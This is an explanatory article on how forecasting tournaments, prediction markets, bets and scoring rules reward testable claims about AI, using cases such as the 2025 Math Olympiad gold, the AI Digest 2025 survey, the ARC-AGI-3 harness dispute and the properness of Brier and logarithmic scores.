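# Falsifiable predictions about AI: how tournaments, markets and scoring rules reward testable claims

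## What makes a claim about AI testable

A falsifiable claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is one that some possible observation would contradict. Researchers, executives, investors and officials make many claims about what AI systems will be able to do, and governments and companies act on them years before anyone can know who was right. Few of these claims are worded so that later events could show them to be wrong. Forecasting tournaments, prediction markets, bets and public scorecards are meant to improve on this, and each needs a claim that someone can check.

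Suppose that in early 2022 one person says "AI will transform mathematics" and another says "an AI system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025". The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students work on six very hard problems. Both people may be right, but it is hard to describe anything that could have happened by the end of 2025 that would have forced the first person to give up their claim. The transformation could still be on its way even if mathematicians had ignored AI altogether, and it could count as having begun if they had started using AI for literature searches.

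The Olympiad claim specifies an event and a threshold. In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind system had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. A year earlier, the company's systems had scored 28 points, enough for silver. Someone who had predicted only that AI would "do well" could have claimed to be right in 2024, even though the systems had fallen short of gold.

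The claim also has a date, without which no number of years without a gold could have proved it false. Even a date can be ambiguous. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk who disagreed about how fast AI would advance, made public predictions about this same event. Christiano later explained, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that the largest point of confusion was whether they had meant the end of 2025 or the start of that summer's contest, about five months earlier.

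A testable claim must also say who will judge the result, which the short form of the claim leaves to the reader. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked DeepMind's answers by the criteria they use for students, though they did not examine the system that produced them. OpenAI announced the same score that month, but three former medalists had marked its answers, according to the announcement quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It lists the trades in a contract that would pay out if either of two outside bodies showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize by the end of 2025. One of them, the AIMO Prize, gives its grand prize only to a model that enters a competition it has approved. In the last trades listed, "yes" sold for a tenth of a cent on the dollar, which means traders were almost certain the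 contract would not pay out, even though most newspaper readers would have said that an AI had won.

With an event, a threshold, a date and a judge, a claim is testable: a stated observation, by a stated date, would settle it.

### Popper and risky predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper made refutation central to how people talk about good predictions. In his 1957 lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, he recalled Vienna in 1919, where friends admired the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler for seeming to explain everything. Popper came to see this as their flaw. In his example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, while an Adlerian could explain both by feelings of inferiority. Because each theory was compatible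 with both acts, neither act was evidence for it.

Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that light bends as it passes the sun, so that stars close to the sun in the sky should look slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing the photograph with one taken at night. If they had found no shift, the theory would have been in serious trouble, and almost nobody who had not read Einstein expected a shift. Popper called such predictions risky and held that only they can support a theory. A prediction is risky only relative to what people would expect without the theory. "The more a theory forbids, the better it is," Popper wrote. Testability therefore comes in degrees, and vagueness lowers it. Popper compared astrologers, and others who word their prophecies too loosely to be proved wrong, to soothsayers.

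Popper was not offering a test of truth, since he allows in the lecture that science often errs and that pseudo-science may stumble on the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* gives the example of Copernicus's sun-centred universe, which at first yielded no prediction that could have refuted it. Astronomers only later worked out how to test it. A claim about AI that nobody can test yet may therefore still be true, but there is good reason to ask what the speaker's confidence is based on.

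Many philosophers of science have since dropped large parts of Popper's view. Popper denied that a successful prediction makes a theory any more likely to be true. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says this was wrong, since evidence commonly raises or lowers rational confidence without proving or refuting anything. It also notes that an apparent refutation may come from a faulty instrument or a mistake in the data. Tests of AI can also mislead, because a system may have seen the answers in training. Joseph Myers, writing in the Lean community's chat archive in 2023, wanted any Olympiad challenge for AI to use new problems and to require entrants to finish training before the contest. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* does support Popper's view of risky predictions, on the basis of probability theory. If an outcome was likely on one hypothesis and unlikely on the others,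 seeing it should greatly increase belief in that hypothesis.

### Why one outcome cannot refute a probability

Popper's examples are flat statements, such as that the stars shift. Careful predictions about AI are more often forecasts, which give probabilities to the possible answers to a question before the answer is known. A single outcome can strictly refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose a forecaster had given the Olympiad claim 30%. Her forecast would have allowed for the gold that came, because things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, but it would also have allowed for no gold. *From Observations to Hypotheses*, a paper on statistical reasoning, warns against treating the improbable as a weaker kind of impossible, because the two "differ in quality, not just in quantity".

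A single forecast of 30% protects the forecaster about as well as vagueness does, so people who grade forecasts do it over many questions. If a forecaster gives 30% to each of ten unrelated events and three happen, her figures look fine. If all ten happen, something has occurred that had a chance of about six in a million by her own figures (0.3 multiplied by itself ten times). That wouldn't logically contradict her forecasts, but nobody would go on trusting them. The events need to be unrelated because one better training method, for example, can change the answers to a dozen questions about AI at once, and those answers may then provide much less evidence than a dozen coin tosses.

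### Five properties that come apart

People who call a prediction good may mean that it is falsifiable, specific, calibrated, accurate or informative. A prediction can have any one of these qualities but lack another.

Whether a claim is falsifiable is separate from whether it is true. "An AI system will never beat a human at Go" is falsifiable, since a single AI win would refute it, and it is false, because DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the professional player Lee Sedol in 2016. If the Olympiad claim said "some day" instead of giving a date, it would be true, since an AI system did reach gold standard, but it would be unfalsifiable, because there would always be another year to wait. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that nobody can definitively refute "unicorns exist", because there is always somewhere else to look. A single event can refute a "never"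 claim or prove a "some day" claim, but both kinds of claim need a date to be fully testable.

A specific claim rules out much of what might happen, so it is less likely to be true by luck. The claim "At least one company will release a new language model next year" is easy to test, but it rules out almost nothing, so its author deserves no credit for being right.

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single claim. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events she gives a 30% chance actually happen, and likewise for her other probabilities. Accuracy is how close forecasts are to outcomes on a stated set of questions. The two can differ. Suppose there are twenty questions about whether AI milestones will be reached, and the answer to ten turns out to be yes. Anna gives every milestone a 50% chance, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't indicate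 which milestones are more likely. Ben gives 80% to the ten that are reached and 20% to the ten that aren't. He is badly calibrated, because everything he gave 80% happened and nothing he gave 20% did. But he is much more accurate than Anna, with an error of 20 percentage points on each question compared with her 50.

The last property, being informative about the thing one cares about, is the easiest to overlook. Few people care about Olympiad medals for machines in themselves. The medal is a proxy for mathematical ability, which is harder to measure. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI about two weeks after the announcements, notes that the five problems the Google and OpenAI systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Five solutions were just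 enough for gold. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, the same systems might have won silver, and the Olympiad claim might have failed with no difference in what AI could do. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* raised a more basic objection, that proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities from winning an Olympiad. The Olympiad claim was falsifiable, fairly specific and true, but one can still reasonably ask how much anyone learned from it.

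### Why it pays to stay vague

Each detail added to a claim gives it another way to fail. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A. Since no probability is above 1, the product cannot be larger than the chance of A alone.

To take made-up figures, a forecaster in 2022 might have put the chance that an AI system would reach gold standard by the end of 2025 at 50%. If one did, the chance that it would work from the ordinary wording of the problems, without an expert first translating them into a formal language, might have been 60%. If both happened, the chance that the public could use the system before the contest might have been 40%.

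| Claim | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard by the end of 2025 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The same, from the ordinary wording | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% |
| The same, with a publicly accessible system | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 12% |

Events roughly followed this story. DeepMind's 2025 system worked from the ordinary wording of the problems, whereas its 2024 systems had needed the translation. But *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), a question on Manifold, where users trade play money, resolved to "no". Someone who predicted all three parts of the story would therefore have been wrong, even if they had thought harder about the subject than someone who correctly predicted only "gold by 2025". *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Yudkowsky raising this problem in 2021. The best-known version of the challenge required developers to release the AI as open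 source before the contest, and he complained that such a "foolish little real-world obstacle" could make the prediction fail even though the technical capability existed.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* explains, the more informative a theory is, the less probable it is, and Popper concluded that scientists should seek improbable theories that survive their tests. That may be workable for a scientist, but a commentator whose audience remembers only hits and misses does better with claims that are unlikely to turn out wrong.

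In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine learning and computer security, observes that people with very confident opinions about AI tend to word them vaguely. Some say that AIs can never reason, but avoid saying that no AI will ever beat a human at Go. Others say that AIs will be as smart as PhDs, but avoid saying that one will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley. Carlini thinks they avoid the precise versions because those can be refuted. This is his impression from conversations, not the result of a survey. These people may not be acting in bad faith, since anyone who drops the details after a few embarrassing mistakes will end up making similarly vague claims. The precise claims also differ in meaning from the vague ones. A program might beat humans at Go without reasoning in the sense the speaker meant, so speakers sometimes have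 good reason to reject the precise version.

Carlini's remedy is to make predictions that are both refutable and calibrated, so that people who turn out wrong can see whether they were confident or guessing. The essay includes about thirty questions on the future of AI. Readers answer half with the probability of a yes, and half with a range they are 90% sure will contain the answer. Giving probabilities removes much of the penalty for detail, because someone who thinks the three-part Olympiad story has a 12% chance can say so without pretending that it is likely.

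### Ways of rewarding a testable claim

People need a reason to make testable claims, and several devices are meant to provide one. One of these is a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast against the outcome. If the rule is "proper", a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

The organisers of a forecasting tournament ask many people the same questions and rank them by their scores. Everyone faces the same mix of easy and hard questions, so the comparison is fairer than one between pundits who each choose their own.

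A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents on a one-dollar contract can be read as a probability of about 30%. Kalshi offered such a contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, on almost exactly the claim discussed here, and its trading volume was about $88,000.

A bet needs only two people who disagree but can agree on the terms. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet with an opponent found on Twitter, with a third person ready to decide the result if the two bettors could not agree on it.

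A scorecard records what someone predicted and how it turned out, and it mostly puts their reputation at stake. Carlini offers readers a modest version, an email every January from 2026 to 2030 with a reminder of their predictions.

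## Turning a claim about AI into a question that can be settled

Before anyone can score, trade or bet on a claim about AI, someone has to write it as a question. The writer decides what the claim means, picks a measurable proxy for it, and adds a threshold, a date, a source for determining the answer and a rule for unforeseen events. Forecasters call these rules the resolution criteria and call applying them resolving the question. Part of the claim's original meaning can be lost at each step, and at several steps someone with an interest in the answer can influence it.

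### What the claim means

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, start from the sentence "AI is going to change everything". They write that most people who hear it picture automated customer service, help with coding and some workers having to retrain. Ren and Khoja mean that AI will surpass almost all human intellectual work within a handful of years and may later reshape the physical world. Both groups can agree with the sentence while disagreeing about nearly everything it covers, so Ren and Khoja replaced it with more than thirty dated questions, each with a probability. For example, they give a 75% chance that an all-robot crew will build a habitable house of at least 1,200 square feet by the end of 2033.

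Expert answers also depend heavily on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions from a large survey of AI researchers. The median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, it was 2116. Someone who asks only about "human-level AI" could get either answer. Better definitions wouldn't remove all disagreement, because, as Sarma and colleagues add, people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

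At the end of 2024, people were arguing about whether AI progress was "hitting a wall", according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). That question can't be settled as worded. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a survey with eleven narrower questions about 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people answered at least part of it.

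Most of the respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, describes them as fairly junior. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general expected.

### Choosing a proxy

Five of the questions used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. The organisers wanted to know whether AI was getting closer to doing AI research, so they chose benchmarks that involve programming, mathematics and using a computer. Four questions used OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The last two were about the revenue of three AI companies and public concern as measured by the polling company Gallup.

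| Question | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems in Python) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
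| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1, so a system can score above 1. The forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Revenue was nearly twice their median forecast.

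The combined FrontierMath forecast almost exactly matched the outcome because two errors offset each other, which makes the result less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score rose from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from after it was about 10% too high.

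Each of these proxies leaves something out. The tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, as Epoch AI points out, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many things going on at once. A system could do very well on the benchmark without being able to automate research. The revenue question left out Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon because their AI income is hard to separate from the rest. The Gallup question measures how many people name technology as the country's most important problem, so it can miss a widespread but milder worry.

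Companies also know which benchmarks people watch. Anthropic often puts SWE-Bench Verified first when it announces a model, and Epoch AI reports that some people's job is to push the score up. Some respondents expected fast progress for this reason, but their forecasts were too high, partly because little room for improvement remained. Together, the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had solved only 87% of the problems, slightly less than the median forecast for a single system. Sarma and colleagues describe two other ways benchmarks lose their value. Test questions leak into training data, and the leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, which means the best systems score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

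### Threshold, date and starting point

When a question uses a threshold, a tiny difference can decide whether the answer is yes or no, as it did with the gold-medal cutoff at the Olympiad. AI Digest avoided this in seven of its eleven questions by asking for a number.

The deadline for every question was 31 December 2025, so the evidence was limited to what somebody had measured and published by then. The RE-Bench outcome came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. For Cybench, the organisers had said they would use the original 40 tasks. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of them and that its model had solved 32, or 82%. If the missing task had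 counted as a failure, the score would have been 80%. The forecasts were well below both scores, but a question with a threshold of 81% would have had a different answer.

Forecasters rely on the starting figures in the question, and a mistake in those figures can do more damage than a vague threshold. The organisers put the three companies' combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents explained that they had expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling gives $14.1 billion from the organisers' figure and $19.2 billion from Epoch AI's. An up-to-date figure would therefore have helped, but even the respondents who expected revenue to triple would have been about $11 billion short, because revenue grew about 4.8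 times.

Some respondents may also have taken "annualised" to mean the total for the whole of 2025, although the organisers had defined the term in their background notes. That total would be much lower for companies growing this fast. Cotra had made this mistake, and her forecast of $17 billion was very close to the actual total for the year. But she then realised that she must have got her number by multiplying the organisers' starting figure, so the misreading had probably made no difference. Epoch AI looked at the 33 written explanations for this question. Nine referred explicitly to annualised revenue, two were clearly about the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell which the respondent meant.

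A correct starting figure can go out of date while a survey is still open. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The starting figure on 20 April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR updated the benchmark to include a newer model.

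### The source that decides

OpenAI was itself the source that settled the four questions about its risk ratings. Anyone can look up the answers, but they depend partly on what the company chooses to report. Similarly, many respondents expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, because such scores would bring more scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason these respondents' forecasts were too low. The companies did publish high scores, but respondents still had to forecast the companies' openness as well as their technology.

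The source of the scores can also change between the start of a question and its end. The 24% that respondents saw for o3 on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's testing, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's. o3 had scored about 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests, so progress over the year was larger than the rise from 24% to 40.7% suggests.

Even a named web page may change. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's posted rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, with one of the changes coming on the same day. A question that relied on that post would have needed a rule about which version counted.

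The same launch produced a much larger disagreement over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, in which an AI system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, describes the two ways it now tests models. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

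GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results of 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. If someone had asked in the summer whether OpenAI's next models would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year, the answer would be yes with the adapter and no with the standard harness, although both scores are correct.

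Each side has a reasonable case. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it was puzzled by the low official scores of an earlier model that had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, a handicap human players don't have. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The foundation has since decided to publish both results because it considers them answers to different questions. The standard harness is better for testing a claim about which company has the best model, but a test with provider-specific settings is probably more relevant to a claim about what customers can do with a product.

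A question resolved by "credible media reports" would have had the same problem. The headline of TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) gives the perfect score without mentioning the harness, while Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, says at the start that the score required a special setup. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%.

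### Events nobody foresaw

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework that four of the survey's questions depended on. Two of these had already resolved to yes, because OpenAI had raised its ratings for cybersecurity and for model autonomy, the ability of a system to act and adapt without human control. Another asked whether OpenAI would rate a model "high" for persuasion, its ability to change people's beliefs. Respondents had given this a median probability of 40%, but the new framework no longer included persuasion, so the organisers left the question unresolved.

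The fourth question, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, was harder to judge because the new framework tracked those risks in a different form. Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that this question, too, would resolve as ambiguous. In the final results it resolved to yes, and Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original standard. That decision is defensible, since the question was about the danger rather than how a document presented it. But it added a miss to the forecasters' record, because their median forecast had been 30% and an ambiguous question would have been excluded.

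There is no sign that OpenAI had the survey in mind when it changed the framework. But the case shows that whoever controls a measure can, even unintentionally, make a question that relies on it impossible to settle by changing it.

Another surprise was xAI's purchase of the social network X, which added revenue unrelated to AI. The question had asked for "publicly reported" revenue, which, read literally, might have included all of it. The organisers decided to estimate xAI's AI revenue instead. This kept to the purpose of the question but replaced a published number with their own estimate.

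Some writers try to deal with such cases in advance. Ren and Khoja's question about whether AI "hallucinations", or invented facts, will be a solved problem by the end of 2028 has an exception for an AI that cites a credible report which later proves wrong. Their question about energy use resolves to yes even if humanity is extinct, as long as an AI civilisation that came from Earth uses enough energy. Exceptions like these prevent some disputes, but each makes the question longer, and forecasters who skim the rules may answer a different question. On RE-Bench, some respondents gave forecasts above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores listed in the survey's notes. Epoch AI suspects these respondents hadn't taken those limits into account.

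### When the wording and the intent come apart

While people were forecasting performance on OSWorld, a major update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and developers began to publish scores on a new version called OSWorld-Verified. Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* copied the survey question and divided the possible answers into bands. Its traders had to work out whether the new scores counted.

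One trader argued that scores on the new version shouldn't count, because the older scores had been measured to a different standard. There was no simple way to convert between them, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 26% to 28% on the original and nearly 36% on the new version, while an OpenAI system had dropped from 36% to about 31%. Eli Lifland, who was responsible for resolving the survey's questions, agreed at first that the original version should decide. If nobody published a score for it, Lifland would make a best guess or cancel the question. A trader who had reread the criteria and comments later reported that the new version did count.

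The written rules made AI Digest the final authority. Its figure was about 72.5%, and in January 2026 Manifold's question resolved to the band from 70% to 80%. Epoch AI first published an outcome of 66.3% for the same survey question, then corrected it to 72.6% after its analysis came out. On the earlier figure, the band from 60% to 70% would have won. The correction also raised the forecasters' error from about 6 percentage points to about 13, so Epoch AI's remark that they had been "fairly close" on OSWorld now looks generous. Naming a final authority allowed the question to be settled, but people who wanted to know how much better AI had become at the 2024 tasks still don't have a clear answer. In markets that use real money, such a ruling also determines who gets paid.

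Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and the forecasting platform Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". Some of the trouble arises without bad intentions. A reader of the same blog, Astral Codex Ten, was disappointed that the organisers of a 2025 forecasting contest had annulled a favourite question, about an AI placing a Starbucks order. The reader concluded that the hardest part is asking the right question with all the necessary exceptions. Annulment is fair in that nobody loses because of an accident of wording, but it also discards whatever the forecasters had got right.

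A loosely worded prediction can also come true in a smaller way than readers expected. The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the leading US labs "on a major leaderboard". In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on a leaderboard for web development. The report graded its prediction as a hit but noted that the lead was on one task, not overall. The wording supports that grade, but many people who read the prediction in 2025 probably imagined something bigger.

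In January 2026, Cotra gave AI about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science by the end of the year. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. But when she wrote that her forecast had been beaten, several people objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she calls the prediction ambiguous as worded but "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. Her reading is plausible, but she chose it after seeing the results, and someone who had bet against the prediction could fairly insist that it required a paper.

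### The proxy gap

Even a perfectly worded question can fail to settle the argument that prompted it. The survey's respondents disagreed about when AI would outperform human workers at everything, and a year of benchmark results did not clearly favour either side. On the benchmark questions, where higher scores were better, respondents who expected this by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. The leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

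According to Epoch AI, people can expect human-level AI to arrive late for two different reasons. Some think that benchmark scores will rise slowly. Others think that scores will rise quickly but that high scores are weak evidence that AI can do real work. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median date for human-level AI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Two such people could make identical benchmark forecasts, see them confirmed, and still disagree as much as before about when human-level AI will arrive.

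This doesn't apply to everyone in the survey. On average, respondents with earlier dates did forecast faster progress on the benchmarks, so part of the disagreement was about speed, but the results do little to settle the rest. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. That inference works only if benchmark scores are a good guide to human-level AI, which people like Erdil dispute. To test that assumption, the two sides would have to find something else they expect to turn out differently, such as how much of a company's work AI takes over at a given benchmark score.

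When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had general intelligence, and it repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's result. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do in the real world.

### Do people ask only what is easy to measure?

One possible objection to this approach is that it steers attention towards whatever somebody already counts. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 give this objection some support. She writes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that this also makes them easier for AI systems than other tasks. A clear goal that a computer can check is useful for training AI as well as for writing questions. If so, a list of testable questions will tend to make AI look more capable than it is at ordinary, messy work. By August 2026, AI systems had earned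 perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, but Cotra thought they were still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. She couldn't tell whether they could organise a child's birthday party. Perhaps they could, and nobody had set it up and documented it.

Epoch AI replies that people can collect more data about the real world. It thinks the respondents did worse on revenue and public concern partly because they had fewer good figures to extrapolate from. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that funders support efforts outside AI companies to track how well AI performs on real tasks over time.

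The revenue question supports this reply. It was one of the few questions about what AI was doing in the economy, and its result was the survey's largest surprise. Respondents could add ranges they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. For each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did contain it, compared with only 58% for revenue. Even a group that expected unusually rapid progress underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, which no benchmark would have revealed. However, this was also the question with the outdated starting figure, the confusing term and the merger. Real-world indicators are closer to what people care about, but they tend to need more judgment to resolve.

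When no indicator exists, a question can name a judge instead. Ren and Khoja ask whether AI will outperform most human mathematicians in every area of research by the end of 2028, and leave the verdict to the mathematician Daniel Litt. Their question is much closer to the real issue than an Olympiad score is. But forecasters must predict Litt's opinion, and the question may go unresolved if he declines to give one.

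Lifland, who resolved the questions and chose the scoring method for the 2025 AI Digest survey, stayed anonymous on its leaderboard because of this role. The organisers ran the survey again for 2026, with questions about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", or how much AI helps the people who use it. It closed on 25 January 2026, and the year it covers has not yet ended. Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a combined annualised revenue of $110 billion, and this time she specifies that she means December's revenue multiplied by twelve.

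## What scoring rules reward and what they ignore

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are the two best-known formulas for grading forecasts after a question resolves. Both are proper, which means they reward honest answers to a given question. But neither gives forecasters a reason to choose a hard question over an easy one, so it is difficult to compare people who answered different questions. This difficulty was central to a 2026 dispute over whether AI systems forecast as well as the best human forecasters.

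### Two ways to measure a miss

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast made with certainty scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

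The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. One group gave an event that later happened a 2.3% chance, and another gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores are (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955 and (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%. The second group thought the event almost four times as likely as the first group did, but its score is only about an eighth lower.

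The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. The group with the lower forecast scores 3.77 and the other group scores 2.45. The first group's penalty is 54% larger, compared with 14% larger under the Brier score.

| Forecast for an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
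| 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score can't go above 1, so it barely separates a forecast of 2.3% from one of 0.1%, although the second probability is 23 times smaller. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so each halving of the probability adds the same 0.69 to the penalty if the event happens. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes the same contrast between the Brier score and the score used by Metaculus, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Someone planning for rare disasters has good reason to care whether a forecaster said one in forty or one in a thousand. But under the logarithmic score, a single careless 0% can ruin an otherwise excellent record.

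### Why honest reports score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports r. If the event happens, her Brier score is (1 − r)², and if it doesn't, her score is r². Her expected score is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Multiplying this out gives r² − 2pr + p, which is the same as

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report doesn't affect the second part. The first part is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so her expected score is lowest when she reports what she believes. The logarithmic score is also proper, because its expected value, −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), is lowest at r = p.

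The derivation also shows that the penalty for a dishonest report is (r − p)². If someone who believes 8.6% reports 2.3%, her expected Brier score rises by 0.004, from about 0.079 to 0.083. That is a 5% increase. Under the logarithmic score, the increase would be about 18%. A forecaster whose readers or clients like confidence might gladly accept either penalty.

Some scoring rules that look natural are not proper. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives the example of the absolute, unsquared difference between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance and reports 30% has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. If she reports 0%, her expected error is only 0.30, so she can expect a better score by claiming a certainty she doesn't have.

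The same article shows how easily a scoring rule can become improper by accident. It introduced the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), because few readers understand squared probabilities. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The article called the index strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index reduces to the unsquared difference, which the article had used as its example of an improper rule. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error and published an addendum explaining why it didn't affect its rankings. Over hundreds of questions, the incentive to misreport should be very small, since no single answer moves the average much.

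All of this assumes that forecasters want the best expected score, which may not be true when only the winner gets a prize.

### Which questions to answer

An honest forecaster who knows the true probability p of a yes has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). That score is 0.0196 when p is 2% and 0.24, about twelve times worse, when p is 40%.

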